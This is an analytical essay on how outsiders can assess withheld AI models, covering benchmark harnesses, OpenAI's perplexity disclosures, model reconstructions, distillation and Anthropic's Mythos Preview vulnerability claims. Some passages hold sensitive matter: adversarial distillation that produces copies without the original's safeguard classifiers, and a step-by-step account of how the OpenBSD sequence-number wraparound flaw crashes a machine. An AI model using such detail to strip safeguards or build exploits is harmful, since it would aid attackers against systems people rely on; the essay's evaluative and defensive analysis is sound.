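The estimate is only as reliable as the scores, and a developer can choose a harness that raises its model's scores. If a better harness raised the score on A from 80% to 90%, the estimate from A would rise by nearly seven points, a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Small differences in score change the estimate even more near 100%. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other, would be 53 points apart on a benchmark with the same slope as A. An outsider would do better to leave out any test on which a model scores close to 100%.

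New training methods can break all of these trends. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called o1 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competitive mathematics exam for American students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Extending the line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would not have predicted that jump. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines OpenAI's chart of o1's results, in which accuracy rises both with training and with the compute the model uses to answer. The chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so where the line climbs steadily, each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the last. The score of a model like this depends on how much compute it may use to answer, so a forecaster has to specify that amount before placing the model on a trend line.

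### OpenAI's perplexity figures

A developer can save outsiders some of this work by disclosing its own measurements. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a series of internal figures going back to GPT-3.5. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the figures as OpenAI's primary way of measuring progress in pretraining. He argued that other developers should publish theirs and that the industry should agree on limits based partly on such figures.

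Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it did not see in training. For each token, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln *p* over all *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity on them would be (0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303)/3, or about 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.8. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

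The table gives reported figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
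| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

These small differences per token add up over a passage. The unreleased model's advantage of 0.029 per token over GPT-6.2 means that it would typically give a correct sequence of 100 tokens about 18 times the probability that GPT-6.2 would. The figure shows outsiders that OpenAI has a stronger base model (the result of pretraining alone) than any it has released, which they could not have learned by testing the public versions.

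Pachocki links the scores to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively in steps, and models scoring below 0.8 have shown what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects the measure to stay informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The staff member, speaking personally, preferred the measure to compute alone because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

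### How much the figures reveal about capability

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's series, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5. An outsider with only these numbers would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

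GPT-5.2's place in the series is also odd because, when OpenAI launched the model, its vice president of research for training, Aidan Clark, told Fortune (2025) that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining. Both accounts could be true if GPT-5.2 was much smaller than GPT-4, as Epoch AI thought GPT-4o was, because matching GPT-4's perplexity at a smaller size would itself have been an improvement in pretraining.

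Another possible explanation is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens, and GPT-4 averages 0.913 on them, for a total of about 274. If the new one splits the same code into 270 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall will average 1.014, which would make it look worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect. Without such a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 might hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

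The choice of text also matters. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, and Pachocki conceded that code is a poor proxy for the general ability of older models. Hindustan Times describes the test data as a fixed snapshot, so at least the material has not changed between models. But a model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code, and no better at chemistry, because its developers added more code to its training data. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticizes the usual practice of reporting one perplexity score for a mixture of texts. Its benchmark measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains of English and code. Outsiders would learn much more from a similar breakdown for OpenAI's models than from the single number.

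Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. That alone may not be a serious problem. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens were independent, even 100,000 tokens would give a standard error of about 0.006, much less than the gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but comparing two models on the same tokens cancels some of that error. A bigger problem is that outsiders have neither the test set nor the base models, so they cannot check the figures.

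Microsoft has disclosed that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, HeadTopics reports. This shows that two companies can use the same test without publishing it. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy. Even if the base models are equally good, the finished products may not be, because the companies may have trained them very differently afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within each company's own models is the most useful thing to follow at first, and wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

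Within one company's series, equal drops in the score don't necessarily represent equal progress. Some tokens in any text are unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from GPT-6.2 to the unreleased model would have removed 18% of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.70, the same step would have removed 48%. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small gain representing a larger leap in intelligence.

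In estimating a particular capability, the biggest gap is between a model's score and the skills that come with it. People were arguing about this long before OpenAI published its figures. A participant in an online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, insisted that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki largely agrees, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these capabilities would appear at those levels.

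Pachocki's clearest example is mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and that it began to get groundbreaking results after upgrading to a model that scored about 0.76. Outsiders who knew that score in advance could have predicted a better model, but not that it would answer a series of long-standing questions. Pachocki expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, not far below the unreleased model's 0.732. He said that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

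## Rebuilding a withheld model

Some outsiders have tried to learn about a withheld model by building an equivalent, known as a reconstruction, and testing that instead. They have to recover or guess at six things:

- The training data, including how the developer filtered and mixed it.
- The architecture, meaning how the model's layers are built and connected.
- The settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights.
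- The compute needed for a training run of the right length.
- Any later training, such as reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- The harness in which the developer measured its results.

Without the original model, rebuilders can check their work only against the developer's published scores. If the scores match, the two models may still differ on anything the developer did not report. If they don't match, the rebuilders can't easily tell which of the six went wrong, or whether they and the developer ran the test differently.

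### Two attempts at GPT-2

In late August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own version. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they started from the code for Grover, a similar model from another research group, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, but left most of Grover's settings alone.

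Recreating the data took more guesswork. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but it never released the collection or its training code, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*. Gokaslan and Cohen gathered pages from links with more than three upvotes. They removed near-duplicates, non-English text and anything shorter than 128 tokens, and left out Wikipedia because several benchmarks use it. They could not find out whether OpenAI had filtered its pages the same way, and their attempts to contact its researchers failed. A sample of OpenAI's documents, published too late for them to use, included texts as short as 40 tokens.

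The students estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and they reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. This is reasonable evidence that they built a model of the same general quality, but perplexity also depends on how the tester prepares the text. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper reported that undoing formatting quirks in the test sets improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. On WikiText2, a test made from Wikipedia articles, the full model was only about 1.6 points better than the next largest version, which had 774 million parameters. An outsider who prepared the text slightly differently could therefore have mistaken a copy of the smaller model for a copy of the full one.

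Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had announced his own 1.5-billion-parameter model that June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he had trained it for about a week on Google hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. Google lent him the machines, and he spent 600 to 800 euros on other cloud services. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a good reason not to.

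His model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy published perplexities for both models, obtained with OpenAI's help. The table adds the figures from OpenAI's paper for its smallest model, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's model | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
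| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

Leahy had followed the published architecture and used at least as much hardware, so the problem was probably in the settings or the data. He was unsure how OpenAI used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and how it changed the learning rate over time. He used a different optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, because OpenAI's choice needed more memory than he had. He also guessed how OpenAI joined documents, and then trained his model mostly on long ones.

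His first measurements had hidden the problem because he had let training text leak into the test text, which tends to make a model look better than it is. He had also taken his published samples from a version only halfway through training. He decided not to release the model. Anyone who had treated the model as a faithful copy of GPT-2 would have badly underestimated GPT-2.

### Comparing copies with the released weights

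Once OpenAI had released the weights, rebuilders could run their own models and the original on the same text with the same code. Most later attempts copied the smallest version, which costs far less to train. *Part 1* (bkkaggle, 2020) reported that its model, trained for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI's, had a perplexity of 21 on the Brown students' collection of web text, compared with 17 for the original. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) reported a model that matched the original's accuracy on HellaSwag but could not match it on LAMBADA or on perplexity for WikiText, so an outsider who had only OpenAI's HellaSwag score would have judged the copy a success.

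In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), Thomas found a similar mismatch. Some of his models had a lower test loss than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but were worse at following instructions after he gave all the models the same further training. He thought the most plausible explanation was that OpenAI had trained its model on far more data than current theory recommends for its size. A bug in his scoring code at one point put his own models in the wrong order, but OpenAI's model was still ahead after he fixed it.

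He could discover the difference only because he had OpenAI's weights and could fine-tune them himself. OpenAI's 2019 paper did not report how well its models followed instructions after fine-tuning. Even with the weights, he had to guess at the cause, since outsiders still have neither OpenAI's training code nor its data.

### Public counterparts to GPT-3

Outsiders could compare their models with GPT-3 more easily than with GPT-2 in early 2019, because they could query GPT-3 through an API. In May 2022, Meta released OPT, a family of models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Meta published the smaller models and gave researchers access to the largest on request. Two months later, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, published BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters.

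Meta's researchers followed GPT-3's published settings where they could, but assembled their own corpus of about 180 billion tokens. They also published a logbook of the training run. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When the model's loss rose sharply, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier point. Someone working only from a paper's list of settings would miss improvised changes like these, which can affect the finished model.

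HELM (2022), a large comparison of language models by Liang and colleagues at Stanford, tested GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM under the same conditions. The table gives each model's accuracy on four tests, to the nearest percentage point.

| Test | GPT-3 | OPT | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 72% | 79% | 70% |
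| NaturalQuestions (facts from memory) | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| MMLU (exam questions, five subjects) | 42% | 32% | 30% |

OPT matched or beat GPT-3 on the first two tests. But on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 17 points above chance and OPT only seven. Whether OPT successfully reconstructs GPT-3 therefore depends on which of these tests matter to the reader.

BigScience wanted BLOOM to be multilingual as well as to match GPT-3. It trained the model on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30% of the data was English. That may explain much of BLOOM's deficit on English tests, but nobody trained an English-only version of the same size to test this.

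API access also revealed a problem with the published scores. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, Meta's researchers could not reproduce OpenAI's result even when they ran GPT-3 itself. They concluded that the two companies were running the test differently. Without this access, the researchers could easily have blamed their own model for the gap.

### Rebuilding AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind described the method but released neither the code nor the trained networks. Tian, Ma and colleagues rebuilt the Go version at Facebook (*ELF OpenGo*, 2019), using 2,000 graphics chips to generate about 20 million practice games. The full training run took 16 days.

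DeepMind's papers omitted several settings. Tian and colleagues had to choose how strongly their program should favour moves it had explored less and how to keep parallel searches from duplicating each other. The AlphaZero paper didn't include the number of past games kept for training, so they used the 500,000 given for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. They ran experiments to see which of these choices mattered.

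ELF OpenGo beat four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to none. Against LeelaZero, then the strongest open-source Go program, it won 980 games and lost 18. An early prototype achieved these results, but the researchers could not reproduce it because they had changed the code during training. They estimated that their final, reproducible model was about 150 Elo points stronger, which would mean winning about 70% of games against the prototype.

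ELF OpenGo's developers had no way to play it against AlphaZero, and described it only as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. AlphaZero's published record in Go was little help. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind had withheld that model too. Even a direct match would have needed careful rules on search time. Doubling ELF OpenGo's search on each move added about 200 Elo points, so an AlphaZero with twice the search time could have looked much stronger for that reason alone.

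Another open program, KataGo, soon overtook the reconstruction, ELF OpenGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo won 246 of 400 games and 254 of 400 games in two matches against ELF OpenGo, and that it had learned about 50 times as efficiently. KataGo may well have been stronger than AlphaZero too, but its matches against ELF OpenGo cannot show whether it was.

### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

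AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 with a detailed description in pseudocode, but withheld the code and weights. Researchers could run the model through a website, which at first limited them to ten predictions a day and to certain molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and several groups set out to rebuild the model.

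The pseudocode was not a complete guide. Ligo Biosciences, one of the first companies to try rebuilding the model, reported that the last step of one module would not affect the predicted structure if the pseudocode were followed literally. ByteDance's researchers, who built a version called Protenix, said they had to correct typographical errors and resolve ambiguous steps.

By September 2024, the company Chai Discovery had a model, Chai-1, that appeared to match DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, Chai-1 was right 77% of the time, compared with the 76% DeepMind had published for its own model. Two months later, DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and let academics apply for the weights, so researchers could compare the models on new structures.

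FoldBench, a 2025 comparison, tested AlphaFold 3 and four reconstructions, including Chai-1 and Protenix. On small molecules attached to proteins, AlphaFold 3 was right in about 65% of cases and Chai-1 in about 51%. On complexes between antibodies and their targets, AlphaFold 3 succeeded nearly half the time and the reconstructions about a quarter to a third of the time. Neither gap was apparent from the published test, where Chai-1 led by one point.

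### What success and failure imply

A reconstruction that performs well shows that outsiders can reach that level of performance, even if their model works quite differently from the original. In 2023, for example, Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The cost can also fall quickly. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train and said he could now beat its combined score on 22 tests for about $73.

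This kind of evidence bears on whether withholding a model prevents misuse. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that if two students could rebuild GPT-2, an overwhelming number of other people could too. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, as calling the work "very easily replicable". Leahy's result suggests it was not quite so easy, but he thought he had found the faults and could fix them. Large companies could already build larger models. A timeline OpenAI published that August lists a GPT-2-style model from Nvidia with 8.3 billion parameters.

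A failed attempt to reproduce a model's capability is much weaker evidence about the original than a successful one, because outsiders often fail for reasons unrelated to whether the capability is real. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a developer claims a surprising capability. If the claim is true, perhaps 20% of outside teams would reproduce it within a year. If it is false, perhaps 5% would reach the same capability by some other route. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim should rise to 80% after one success, but fall only to about 46% after one failure. A team with the developer's code, data and budget would fail less often, so its failure would be stronger evidence against the claim.

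### Guesses about Mythos

People trying to rebuild Claude Mythos Preview had much less information, because Anthropic had not published its architecture. The developer Kye Gomez started OpenMythos within two weeks of the announcement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026). Gomez calls it a theoretical reconstruction based only on public research and speculation.

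His guess is that Mythos is a looped transformer. Most language models pass their input through a long stack of different layers, each with its own weights. A looped one passes it through the same few layers many times, so it can do more computation without storing more weights. PyPI's *OpenMythos*, the page from which Gomez distributes the code, describes each pass as:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*·*h*ₜ + *B*·*e* + Transformer(*h*ₜ, *e*)

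Here *h*ₜ is the model's internal state after *t* passes, *e* is the encoded input, and *A* and *B* are learned numbers that set how much of the state and the input to carry forward. If *A* is too large, the state grows with every pass until training fails.

Gomez cites papers on looped transformers and a number of social-media posts. The papers are evidence that such models can work, but they don't show that Anthropic built one. He also cites Mythos's behavior, saying it handles new problems unusually well but recalls facts inconsistently. He cites no tests for either observation, and when he began the project only Anthropic and its chosen partners and testers could use the model. Even so, he writes that Mythos "almost certainly" has some mechanism for deciding when to stop looping.

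The best benchmark evidence comes from GraphWalks, which asks a model to trace connections through a very long list. Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, notes that Mythos scored 80% on the longest version, compared with 38.7% for Opus 4.6. Wang thinks a looped design would be consistent with the jump but calls the idea speculation.

A larger ordinary model, or one with better training on long documents, might have improved just as much. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, makes a similar point about rumours that GPT-6 Astra is looped. A looped model might need to write out fewer reasoning steps, but so might a bigger one. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that Mythos is looped, and that a looped model would be twice as likely as any other to show the jump on GraphWalks, the benchmark result should raise their estimate only to about 10%.

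In *architecture verified mythology intact*, a blogger tested the code by running the one-billion-parameter version on a home computer. Gomez had used a published method for keeping *A* below 1, and it worked as described. With *A* at about 0.37, the size of the internal state settled at about 144 after eight passes. When the blogger forced *A* up to 2, the size reached 23,232. But the code crashed when run for more passes than the preset maximum, although running extra passes on harder problems is one of the design's main attractions.

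The tests were a useful check on the code and the research behind it, but the blogger concluded that neither they nor any further tests would reveal anything about Claude Mythos. The model in most of these tests was untrained, so its answers were meaningless. Gomez provides settings for models of up to a trillion parameters, but these do not supply Anthropic's data, its later training or the computing power to use them.

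### Training on a model's outputs

Distillation can work despite some of these gaps, because a developer who trains a model on another model's answers does not need to know the original's architecture or data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the method can transfer knowledge and capabilities to a smaller model "with minimal performance loss".

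How much a copy learns depends on what it is trained on. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the copies had improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover well. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style much more readily than its factual knowledge, so a tester who relied on general impressions would have greatly overestimated them.

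OpenAI has since studied the transfer of a more specific skill. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), the company describes training copies of a student model on a stronger teacher model's work. The tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of that reasoning.

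After the first round of training, the student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the other student. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both models could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and did worse when they had less. The exact reasoning therefore seems to help, but later training can matter at least as much. OpenAI ran the study internally and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of copying, so an outside replication would be valuable.

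OpenAI's main safety concern is that a copy can acquire skills without the original's safeguards. Safeguard classifiers are separate systems, so training a copy on the original's answers does not reproduce the classifiers. A copy trained on harmless programming and defensive work may also learn skills that would help an attacker. Testing the original with its safeguards on would then underestimate what people could do with the copy.

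An independent reconstruction is stronger evidence that others could have reached a capability alone than a distilled copy is, because the copy's builders needed the original's outputs. Outsiders may not know which of the two a model is. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes anonymous claims that two Chinese companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. Nobody has published the records that could confirm this, and two models can give similar answers even if neither learned from the other.

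Copying a model's outputs also requires access to them. People outside Anthropic's programme could train only on whatever Mythos Preview answers the company and its partners published. Training on Fable 5's answers about hacking would not have helped much either, because in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 wrote most of them.

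## Judging a withheld model by its published results

Outsiders can check whether some of a model's results are correct without having access to the model or trusting its developer. A mathematician can read a proof, a programmer can reproduce a software flaw, and an examiner can mark an answer to a contest question.

A correct result does not show how the developer got it. A company that publishes ten solved problems chose which results to publish, and it may have given its model ten problems or 10,000. It may have spent a few dollars on each, or millions, and its researchers may have suggested an important step. Someone who has checked all ten solutions knows that the model, perhaps with help, can sometimes solve problems like these, but not how often or at what cost.

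### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by the company's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes the search. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. The model had first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs, and each copy of it then focused on a different file. At the end, another copy checked the reports.

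Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by then, so Anthropic withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers. The table shows what outsiders could check in some of the cases Anthropic described.

| Software | Claimed finding | What was public in April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely | A patch and a technical description |
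| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | A technical description, and fixes for three of the others |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | A 17-year-old flaw that gives an attacker full control of a server | A technical description and an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-4747 |
| Linux | Nearly a dozen exploits, each combining several flaws | A recent fix, but no full descriptions |
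| An unnamed program for running virtual machines | A flaw that lets a guest machine corrupt its host's memory | A cryptographic hash |
| Major web browsers | Exploits for all of them | Two cryptographic hashes |

A patch is good evidence that a flaw existed, because maintainers have looked at the report and changed their code, but it doesn't show who or what found the flaw. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human help after the initial request, and that an independent company got the public Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance. Outsiders could repeat the experiment with Opus 4.6 but not the one with Mythos Preview, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of the difference in autonomy. The UK government's testers had access to Mythos Preview, and according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,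 they also saw it find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws was harder to check. Anthropic's security contractors reviewed 198 reports, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them, and were within one level on 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the remaining reports were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But the company sends its contractors the most severe findings rather than a random sample, so the reviewed reports may not be typical. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that the model's system card has no count of zero-day flaws, list of public records or false-positive rate.

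Anthropic published some costs and failures. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. In Linux, the model found memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans.

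Maintainers can judge a bug-finding model better than most outsiders, because they also see the reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic says all 112 bug reports it sent Firefox's maker, Mozilla, from the older Opus 4.6 were real bugs. Mozilla later had its own access to Mythos, so its engineer Brian Grinstead could directly compare Mythos 5.2 with its predecessor. His report of a large improvement is therefore better evidence of progress than a list of patches, though a count of false alarms would make it more useful.

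### What a cryptographic commitment proves

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for some of the flaws it could not yet describe. It put each document through SHA-3, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and posted the string. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from the string, or to create a second file with the same one. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the string in the original post to check that the document has not changed.

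If the document Anthropic releases matches the hash it published earlier, Anthropic had that exact document when it posted the hash and cannot have copied it from a report that someone else published later. This assumes that outsiders saved a copy of the post at the time, since Anthropic could edit the page. A match does not prove that the flaw is real, that Mythos Preview found it, or that the search took only a few attempts. Until the document is released, the hash proves almost nothing, because any document can be hashed.

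A developer could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the documents that turned out well. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes whose documents the developer never publishes. Anthropic promised to publish each document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. In mid-July its post listed 15 hashes, two of them for a single FreeBSD finding, and the 135-day limit had not yet passed for anything reported on the day of the announcement. Even if all 15 documents match their hashes, they will cover only a tiny part of a claim about thousands of vulnerabilities.

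### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested whether finding them requires a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It gave code from Anthropic's showcase findings to small, cheap, open-weight models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis. He concludes that the advantage in finding flaws comes from the system around a model, not the model itself.

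The results varied a good deal. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole published OpenBSD attack in one run and proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". In a separate replication by the security firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

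But AISLE had shown the models the vulnerable function, often with a hint. One hint, quoted in the forum discussion *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (evelinag, 2026), was "consider wraparound behavior", which reveals much of the OpenBSD flaw. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that a recipient has confirmed receiving. It compares positions in the data using 32-bit numbers, which wrap round when they get too large. An attacker can name a position so far away that the program treats it as both before a gap and after everything confirmed so far. The program then deletes the only item on its list, tries to attach a new item to the deleted one, and crashes. Someone reading the whole kernel would first have to suspect that one comparison among many thousands of lines of code.

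False alarms also make the search harder. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18 and 12 false positives out of 18. If those rates held for 1,000 functions with one vulnerable function among them, the models would flag that function and about 666 others. The sample is small, so the real false positive rate could be quite different, but even a much lower one would leave a maintainer with a long list to check.

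Anthropic's harness also narrowed the search, and some of AISLE's defenders argue that any good system would supply similar context. That is fair, but Anthropic pointed each copy of its model to a whole file without telling it what kind of flaw to expect. The model could also run the program, and a memory-error detector confirmed the crashes, which removed most false alarms.

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* raises the same objection and notes that sceptics had widely cited AISLE's test. Fort replied in the essay's comments that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's full system, which he said had matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos at finding new flaws in heavily tested programs such as curl and OpenSSL. If so, those results are better evidence than the experiments, because nobody can give hints about an unknown flaw. They would show that Mythos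 Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but not that it was incapable. To compare the two systems fairly, someone would have to run both on the same programs with the same budget and count the false alarms.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fell into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The model produced most of them by following one fixed procedure, using on average as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

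OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A day was too short for anyone to read most of the collection, so the number of withdrawals is weak evidence of the total number of errors.

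By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

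Opinions of the writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than he had seen before. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of publication the start of a new era.

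Specialists have looked most closely at the "quasi-Riemann" result. The points where the zeta function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros have a real part (one of their two coordinates) of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript gives a weaker limit of 11/12. Nobody had previously established any fixed limit below 1.

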